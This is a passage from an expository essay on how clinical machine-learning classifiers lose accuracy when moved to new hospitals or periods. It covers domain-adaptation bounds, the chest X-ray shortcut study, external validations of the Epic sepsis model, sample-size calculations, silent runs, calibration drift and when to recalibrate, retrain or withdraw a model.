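To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often at the target than at the source, and at the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

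Suppose the triage classifier has a 10% error rate at the first hospital, λ is 5%, and the best classifier for telling the two hospitals' records apart is right 60% of the time. Then ½d is 20%, and the upper bound on the triage classifier's error rate at the second hospital is 35%. If the best classifier for telling the records apart were right 95% of the time, ½d would be 90% and the bound would exceed 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

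The λ term matters most when labels change. Suppose two sites have the same inputs, but the correct label flips for 15% of them. A rule that is perfect at the training site is then 85% accurate at the new one. Its source error and d are both zero, and λ is 15% because any rule is wrong on each flipped input at one site or the other, so the bound equals the actual error. More data from the training site would not help, because it would carry the old labels. A rule could still be 100% accurate at the new site, and with enough labels from there the hospital could recover all 15 points.

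Without new labels, λ is unknown, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would hardly need to adapt an old classifier. A reassuring value of one term can't be relied on to make up for not knowing another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which cases are spaced evenly along a line. The source cases fall on the odd-numbered points and all have label 0, while the target cases fall on the even-numbered points and all have label 1. Any threshold on the line splits the two sets of inputs in almost the same proportions. No input has two different labels, so the covariate shift assumption holds, and a threshold rule can be perfect at either site. But a rule learned at the source is wrong on nearly every target case. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this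 kind of failure without labelled target cases or a further assumption. It also shows that reweighting the old data can greatly improve accuracy on one task and ruin it on another that looks the same from the available data.

### How loose the bound is

The bound's numerical value is nearly useless for planning. When Ben-David and colleagues applied an approximation of their theory to Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target, the divergence from book or DVD reviews was by itself well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They warned that their plotted values should not be used as estimates of the true error, although the curves had similar shapes and error was higher for more distant products. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the looseness to the divergence, which is calculated for the worst-case pair of classifiers even though one of the two, the deployed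 classifier, is already known.

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keep the deployed classifier fixed and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic still disagrees little on target data, the classifier's error has probably not grown much. Their bound on target error is the classifier's source error plus the increase in disagreement from source to target data, with an allowance for sampling error.

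The bound was tested on 11 image benchmarks. Excluding networks trained to hide the difference between sites, it held for 98.9% of shifts but was 15 percentage points away from the true error on average. A rival method that estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence was only 6.7 points away, but it overestimated accuracy for 70% of the shifts, so a hospital that wants a safe figure has to accept a pessimistic estimate.

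Even the safe figure can be wrong. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can score perfectly on the training objective Rosenfeld and Garg used without being the critic that disagrees most. A weak critic makes the bound too low, which can make a wrong bound look tight. The paper's replacement objective found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested.

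Both methods also assume that a given input has the same true label in both places. The inputs at the recoded hospital had not changed, so no critic could disagree with the classifier more often after the revision than before. Apart from the sampling allowance, the bound would have stayed at the old 4% error while the true error was 16%.

### Shortcuts and the chest X-ray study

A classifier can also lose accuracy because of shortcut learning, in which it relies on a pattern that goes along with the label in the training data but has little to do with what its users care about, like the newswire's name in Verma's collection of news articles. Shortcuts are possible because of underspecification, meaning that many rules do equally well on the training data and the test, and neither determines which one the algorithm learns. Suppose one X-ray classifier uses the appearance of the lungs and another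 uses a mark left by the scanner used for the sickest patients. Both might score 90% on a random split, but at a hospital without that scanner, the first could stay at 90% while the second did no better than guessing.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how this happens with real images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and measured AUROC on held-out images from each place:

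| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, the model did significantly worse on data from elsewhere than on data from its training source. The strangest result is that the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled images, far higher than on either hospital's images separately, although the pool contained nothing else.

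The explanation is that the classifier could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was almost 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images, so ranking those images above the NIH ones largely ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Scoring each patient by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled set. To check that the images revealed the hospital, the researchers trained a network to identify it, and the network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but in a sample of 100 NIH images, about three quarters of the regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

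Then came an experiment that isolated the cause. The researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on pooled images | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
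| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent decline in the Indiana column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance in every row but the first.

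The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on its original test and 0.116 less in Indiana. But the original score partly reflected its ability to recognise the hospital rather than pneumonia. When tested on one hospital at a time, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805, so much of the apparent loss could not be recovered. It's worth recomputing the original test score separately for each site, scanner or ward before planning repairs.

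Training a model for one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department images from inpatient images perfectly, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also used a looser standard than the other sites, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the difference between hospitals may come from different definitions of pneumonia.

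### What the benchmarks found

In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, following its original recipe as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The researchers found no sign that a decade of competition had fitted models to the old test set, and suggested that the new images were slightly harder. So even a careful attempt to reproduce the original distribution shifted it enough to reduce accuracy.

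WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, gathered datasets with naturally occurring shifts between hospitals, countries, camera locations or years. In its tumour-detection task, ordinary training gave about 93% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in the training set and about 70% on slides from a new hospital. Training methods meant to produce robust models generally didn't close the gaps across the benchmark.

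The same year, Miller and colleagues reported a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". When they plotted many models by their accuracy on the original distribution and on a shifted one, the points often fell close to a straight line, so models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the shifted data. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) offers some theoretical support, deriving a bound in which quantities fixed by the source domains govern the error in a new one. If the pattern held everywhere, a buyer could choose the classifier with the highest test score and expect it to be the most accurate one available after the shift, though less accurate than it was on the test.

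Accuracy on the old test data doesn't always correlate strongly with accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations in the WILDS tumour task and for some artificial image distortions, and in the American road-accident data described earlier, old test scores were nearly useless for choosing a model. Underspecification gives a reason to expect this, because two models with the same score may use different patterns, only some of which still hold in the new data.

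### What large pretrained models have changed

Those benchmark figures all come from older models, most of them trained on a single dataset. Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a very large, varied dataset, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar. An early example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web and released in 2021. CLIP lost much less accuracy on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet than models trained on ImageNet alone.

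Some of that robustness came from training on images similar to those in the tests. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web images after removing those that shared a style with the tests, and found that the removed images explained a significant part of the original performance. The robustness is still useful to a hospital, whether it comes from generalisation or from training on images from similar scanners. But the hospital can't assume that it extends to local equipment or record systems that were absent from the web.

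Pretraining has helped less when the meaning of the inputs changes. TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, has weaker results under concept shift, which is consistent with this. Adding more web data would not show that a particular hospital has revised its coding manual.

Language models help most once some local labels exist. The 2024 study of 7,650 pairs of places wrote out each table row as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained classifiers on those numbers. Without local labels, this improved robustness only inconsistently, but the classifiers adapted well to a new place with as few as 32 labelled cases from it. Recovering accuracy therefore takes fewer labels than it used to, though 32 cases are far too few to confirm that the recovery has worked.

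### Whether robust training removes the gap

Domain generalisation is meant to let a model be trained once so that later shifts do no harm. The model is trained on several labelled sources, favouring patterns that hold in all of them. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses unlabelled records from where the model will be used, typically so that the model represents old and new cases similarly.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested domain generalization and domain adaptation on the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Four hours after admission, small neural networks predicted whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than another three days, need a ventilator within a day or develop sepsis within a week. The researchers trained models on records from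 2008–2010 and applied them to later periods. Performance fell by different amounts across the tasks, and it fell most for sepsis, where AUROC dropped by as much as 0.090.

They translated the sepsis results into a scenario with 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training data | Period of use | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
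| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Doctors who kept the original model for nearly a decade would have had about one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients than its first test suggested. Adaptation barely changed the result. The adaptation result in the table is based on 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019. Across all the tasks and methods, some adapted models did slightly better than models trained in the ordinary way on the same years, and others did slightly worse. When the researchers used validation data to choose how strongly to apply each method, the chosen settings tended to be so weak that they hardly affected training, and stronger settings brought no improvement.

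Making old and new cases look alike can fail because a condition may be more common in one group than in the other. If 10% of the old patients have the condition and only 2% of the new ones do, a model in which the two groups look identical has to place about 8 healthy patients out of every 100 new ones among the sick. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such matching failed when the outcome became more or less common, or when its relation to the features changed.

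Adding newer labelled data, from 2011–2016, cut missed cases from five to three and false alarms from 32 to 29. That model also learned from more patients, so the gain was not purely due to recency. But the model trained only on 2017–2019 data beat the 2008–2016 model on most tasks, by up to 0.071 in AUROC, despite learning from fewer patients, so recent data were evidently more useful than a larger amount of older data.

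As a rough estimate based on the 2017–2019 model, about nine of the 32 false alarms and one of the five missed cases could have been avoided. The researchers acknowledge that a hospital couldn't have had this model in 2017, because the labels did not yet exist. The study covers one hospital and fairly simple networks, and its three-year blocks can't show how quickly the models got worse.

Adaptation has worked when its users knew what had changed. The prior correction of Saerens and colleagues recovered most of the available accuracy in their artificial test because they had built the data to have only label shift. Users of the intensive-care methods did not know the type of shift, and I would not expect such a method to do much better on another hospital's unlabeled records.

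### Deciding what to repair

With some labels from the new site, the hospital can find out where its errors come from. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky set out a way to split a drop in performance in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x at the old site and R_Q(x) its average error on the same input at the new one. The method compares the two on a shared distribution S, made up of inputs that occur at both sites:

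E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

Only the middle bracket changes the relation between input and label, and it keeps the inputs fixed. The first bracket changes the inputs from the old mix to the shared one, and the last changes them from the shared mix to the new one.

Suppose 80% of patients at each hospital have familiar records. The classifier's error rate on these records is 10% at the old hospital and 15% at the new one. The remaining 20% of patients are routine check-ups at the old hospital, with a 5% error rate, and transfers from nursing homes at the new one, with a 40% error rate. Total error therefore rises by 11 points, from 9% to 20%. Moving from the old mix to familiar records accounts for 1 point of the rise, the changed relation for 5, and the nursing-home patients for the other 5.

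Recovering the 5 points lost to the changed relation requires new labels for familiar kinds of patient, or a new input that explains why their risk has changed. Recovering the 5 points lost on nursing-home patients requires examples of such patients, unless their records are so ambiguous that no model could exceed 60% accuracy on them. The split can't show whether that is the case, but a trial with a few hundred labelled nursing-home patients can. If the model hardly improves, the next step is probably to record more information about them.

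This diagnosis needs fewer labels than retraining does. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky consider a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where there are enough labels to evaluate a model but not to train one. Averages can still mislead, because a 5-point rise in error across all familiar records could be a 25-point rise in a fifth of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the same split to search for such subgroups. A domain expert chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding, and the method then searches for the variables that account for each group's loss.

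If the hospital keeps collecting labels, the old data eventually do more harm than good. Ben-David and colleagues used their bound to calculate when this happens. For inputs and a divergence like those of their product reviews, the threshold was about 3,130 labelled target cases. A weighted mixture of old and new data can be best below that number, but above it the bound favours training on the new cases alone, however many old ones are available. The bound is loose, so the exact figure deserves little trust. A hospital can find its own threshold by training with and without the old records and comparing the results on held-out local cases.

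## Measuring accuracy at the place of use, before and after release

The second hospital needs labelled local cases, both before and after release, to measure how accurate the triage classifier is on its own patients, because it can't calculate this from the developers' data. The steps, in order, are to split the existing test data by site and date, validate the model on local cases, run it silently, release it, monitor it, and decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw it. The early steps take little effort, but some problems can only be caught by the later ones.

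### Splitting the test data by site and date

The developers can start with the data they already have. If the data come from five hospitals, they train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. To test for change over time, they train on earlier years and test on later ones. All of a patient's records have to go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model can do well by recognising patients from the training data.

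The spread of the results is more useful than the average. Suppose AUROC on the left-out hospitals is 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67. The average of 0.82 looks acceptable, but staff at a sixth hospital need to know whether their hospital resembles the one with 0.67. This kind of test can reveal only shifts already present in the developers' data. If all five hospitals use the same records software, the test can't show how well the classifier would perform at a hospital that uses different software.

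Published results from other hospitals vary just as much. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that infection can cause. The average AUROC was 0.913, and the 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.887 to 0.933. A hospital about to install such a model needs the 95% prediction interval, 0.660 to 0.983, which is the range in which AUROC at a new site would probably fall.

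The review gives only weak evidence that local testing explains the high average, although most of the studies tested a model on data from the same source as its training set. Five studies used external or multi-hospital retrospective data, and their AUROCs, from 0.846 to 0.970, lie within the range of the rest. Because the studies used different models and different patients, this comparison can't show how much performance any one model loses when it moves to a new hospital. Lee and colleagues add that models built on one hospital's data have sometimes done better than models tested on public databases, perhaps because they fit local practice and perhaps because they overfit it. They also found that 23 of the 34 studies reported neither calibration nor alarm thresholds.

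### Validating on local cases: the Epic Sepsis Model

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a source its developers did not use. The best-known example is a test of the Epic sepsis alarm, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed and the University of Michigan Hospital turned off in April 2020. According to the University of Michigan's *Dr. Singh and Collaborators Find Private Health Prediction Model Performing Poorly*, Epic claimed that the alarm's predictions were 76% to 83% accurate, though those figures are almost certainly AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

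Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, so the pandemic played no part in the result. AUROC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the counts were as follows, as Mind Matters (2021) set them out:

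| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of hospital stays with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and 88% of those alerts were false. That gives it an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a rule that never raises an alert.

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company as also saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is partly valid for the count of false alarms but not for the AUROC,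 which doesn't depend on a threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more cases. The 183 patients are 7% of the 2,552, the same 7% that the researchers had given as evidence against the model, and the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of the 183.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from their different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, according to MedCity News (2021). The Michigan researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically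 meaningful one.

The timing matters because a model can look accurate by detecting that doctors are already suspicious. In a later Michigan study, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' suspicion. A hospital validating an alarm should therefore discard all scores produced after the staff began to act.

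Results elsewhere were mixed. Epic pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, which found the model more accurate than the early warning score in use there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations. A third hospital could not have used Colorado's result or Michigan's to predict how accurate the model would be for its own patients.

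### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. The new version predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and failing organs.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had adopted the new version. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the cases:

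| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic visits excluded because there was no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new one beat it at every site and every threshold, which lends some support to Epic's point about tuning. But the new version also had a different algorithm and a different target, and all four sites tuned it, so nobody can tell from these results how much the tuning contributed.

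The thresholds show why one hospital can't copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there. The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of the septic visits at Michigan, so the alarm caught 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of the total. An alarm could hardly have helped them, but managers should know that the 60% excludes them.

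The unit of counting also changes the result. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, but the table counts a whole visit as one case. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted single scores, giving credit only for sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. By that count, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still have been false.

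As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### How many labelled cases to collect

Suppose the triage classifier was right on 90% of cases in the developers' test, and the second hospital wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 85%. The number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

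where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the lower one. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With 90% and 85%,

n = (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.05² ≈ 315.

A fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 85 cases to detect, and a fall to 88% about 1,850. The formula treats the old 90% as exact. If the hospital instead compares two periods and has to estimate accuracy in both, it needs about 685 cases from each.

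Overall accuracy is the easiest metric to measure. But to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the hospital needs about 315 patients who have the condition, which means labelling about 15,750 patients if the prevalence is 2%.

The labelled cases also have to represent all patients. Doctors usually follow up the patients a classifier has flagged, and those records show false alarms but not missed cases. Among 1,000 patients at the second hospital, following up the 116 flagged ones would find 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, but not the two missed cases among the other 884. A hospital can save work by labelling all the flagged patients and only a random sample of the rest, then weighting the sample to represent all the unflagged patients.

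### Running the model silently, then releasing it

In a silent run, the model scores live patients, but nobody who treats them sees the scores. This catches errors that a test on stored records can miss. For example, suppose a nurse takes blood at nine o'clock, the laboratory reports the result at eleven, and the system files it under nine. A test on the stored record would let the classifier use that result for a prediction at ten, although the live classifier wouldn't have had it yet.

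The silent run in London exposed the outdated mammography threshold before any woman had to attend a needless appointment.

A silent run also gives cleaner labels than the hospital can collect after release, because once staff act on the alarms, they change the outcomes. Suppose that 90 of 180 alarms are true, and that prompt treatment prevents the predicted outcome in 30 of those 90 cases. Those 30 alarms will look false in the records, and the share of true alarms will seem to have dropped from 50% to 33%.

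The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 so that an infection counts as suspected only if the patient gets cultures and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts staff to order them can therefore help create the label that confirms it. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

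The main argument against a silent run is delay. If the classifier is good, patients go without its help during the run, which may have to last months for a rare condition. Silencing an alarm that staff already depend on may also be impractical. The four health systems in the Epic study thought so, and they let the new version raise the alarms while the old one ran in the background.

Before release, the hospital should write down the baseline figures, the largest drop it will tolerate and the name of someone who can switch the model off. Kopanitsa argues that approval should be conditional on such a plan. Responsibility can't rest with the developers alone, because the hospital's own workflow and data systems often cause the decline. Starting with one or two wards makes sense because a mistake there affects fewer patients. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to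 Bedside*, want hospitals to track the model's performance, the number of alerts, how often staff override them, how long staff take to act and what happens to the patients. They also advise against using any alarm if nobody can say what staff should do differently when it sounds.

### Estimating accuracy while the labels are late

After release, the hospital has to wait for the labels. In the systems Kopanitsa studied, the delay was one to three days for transfers to intensive care, up to two weeks for sepsis, and up to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. In the meantime, the hospital can try to estimate accuracy from the classifier's own outputs.

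The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. Suppose, as before, that the triage classifier gives flagged patients a 50% risk and the others a 1.2% risk. Its confidence is then 50% for each patient it flags and 98.8% for each patient it clears. At the developers' hospital, where it flagged 18% of patients, its average confidence was 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 98.8%, or 90%, which matches its accuracy. At the second hospital, it flags 11.6% of patients, and its average confidence rises to 93.1%.

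Whether the 93.1% estimate is right depends on the type of shift. If this is covariate shift and the scores are well calibrated for each kind of patient, accuracy has risen to 93.1%. If it is label shift, accuracy is still 90% and the estimate is about three points too high.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant called average thresholded confidence. If the classifier was right on 90% of the old test cases, the hospital finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded, then counts how many new cases exceed it. If 820 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This works as long as cases with a given confidence level have the same error rate in both places. It fails when the classifier is confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, which may be why the confidence-based method in Rosenfeld and Garg's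 comparison overestimated accuracy so often.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn estimates of this kind into a formal test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take labelled cases from the original source that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is right, using signals such as its highest probability and how evenly it spreads its probabilities.
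2. Apply this regression to the old test set and to the new unlabelled cases, and average the results to get an estimated accuracy for each.
3. Test whether the new estimate is lower than the old one by more than a chosen margin.

The suitability filter starts from the assumption that the classifier is unsuitable, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. With the filter, a small sample therefore leads to a verdict of "inconclusive" rather than false reassurance. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the old cases and 88% on the new ones, and the margin is 5 points, which puts the limit at 85%. If each set has 1,000 cases and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. The new estimate is 3 points above the limit, more than four standard errors, so the classifier passes. At 86%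 it would be only 1.5 standard errors above the limit, and the result would be inconclusive.

The filter detected every accuracy loss greater than 3 points on a benchmark of satellite images that differ by year and region. But the regression is trained on data from the original source, and its estimates must also be well calibrated on the new cases. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the two populations differ. If the new patients are a subgroup of the old population, developers can calibrate the regression separately on every subgroup they can identify. Otherwise, Pouget and colleagues recommend regular quality checks and an adjusted margin.

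None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, for the same reason that the label-free alarms described earlier can't. At the hospital that revised its coding manual, the filter would have passed the classifier despite its 12-point loss of accuracy. A low accuracy estimate is a good reason to investigate, but these methods don't replace labels.

### Four hospital systems after release

Kopanitsa followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

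| | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before release | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| System D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope shows whether a model's probabilities are spread correctly. It is the b in

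log-odds(actual) = a + b · log-odds(predicted),

which researchers fit to a set of predictions and outcomes. The intercept a moves all the risks up or down together. If a is 0 and b is 1, the probabilities are right. If b is below 1, they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so AUROC can't register the problem.

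In the first six months, AUROC in Systems A and B fell by 0.01, within the margin of error, while the slope fell by 0.13, well outside it. System D was an exception, with the largest drop in AUROC of the four systems (0.07) and the smallest drop in slope.

Missing and late inputs were more closely associated with the decline than changes in patient demographics were. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for patient demographics, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Missing inputs were clearly associated with the decline in all four systems, late data in all but System C, and demographics in none. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The hospital can detect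 these gaps as soon as the model runs, long before the labels arrive.

All of this evidence comes from one author and one organisation, and outsiders cannot check the systems because they are anonymised. The results are also only associations. New records software, for example, could cause both the missing inputs and the poor calibration. The figures are monthly, so each system supplies at most about two dozen data points.

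Not every model gets worse in this way. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on earlier records from two German hospitals, then tested them on records up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models remained as useful for decisions as before. Several of the researchers worked for the software vendor Dedalus HealthCare. The tests also used stored records, which are less likely to show the late and missing inputs of a live system.

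### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing

A hospital that tests accuracy every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes (1 − 0.95¹²). Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests would bring that chance below 5%, but the hospital would then need about 540 labelled cases a month instead of 315. Following the order that Kopanitsa proposes is cheaper. Missing inputs, delays and changes in the scores prompt an investigation within days, and the hospital later uses labels to confirm how much accuracy the model has lost.

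The investigation should start with the data feed. If laboratory results now arrive an hour later than before, restoring the old timing may repair the predictions, while retraining would only fit the model to the faulty feed.

If the feed is sound and the model still ranks patients well, the hospital can recalibrate it by fitting a and b to local cases and using them to correct every probability. With only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred labelled cases may be enough if they include a fair number of patients with the condition. When only prevalence has changed, the prior correction is enough and needs even less data. Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking, so it could have brought System A's slope back to 1 but could not have recovered the 0.04 of AUROC that the system lost.

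If the model has become worse at ranking patients, it needs retraining, with new inputs if the old ones no longer separate the patients. Retraining takes many more labels, and those labels now reflect treatment that the model prompted. The retrained model is a new model, so it needs its own local validation and silent run.

Withdrawal is right when the alarm does more harm than good. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues measured usefulness by net benefit. To calculate it, divide the number of false alarms by the number staff would accept to find one patient, then subtract the result from the number of true alarms. The second hospital has 18 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients. If staff would accept nine false alarms per patient found, the net benefit is 18 − 98/9, or about 7 patients. If they would accept only five, it is 18 − 98/5, or about −2, and the hospital would do better with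 no alarm.

This sum also credits the alarm with finding patients whom staff would have found anyway. If nine false alarms offset one patient found, the Epic model's net benefit at Michigan was 843 − 6,128/9, or about +160. It falls to about −500 if only the 183 patients whom staff might have missed count as a gain.

### What the law requires

US device law sets no minimum accuracy for a classifier. A manufacturer must convince the Food and Drug Administration that its device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and afterwards must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The agency can order surveillance of particular devices, and it can approve a plan in advance that lets a manufacturer retrain a model within stated limits. As of October 2026, no general rule requires manufacturers or hospitals to keep measuring accuracy in use.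 Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis that found the agency had relied on retrospective studies at a single site to authorise most AI devices. They also note that much of health AI falls outside conventional regulation.

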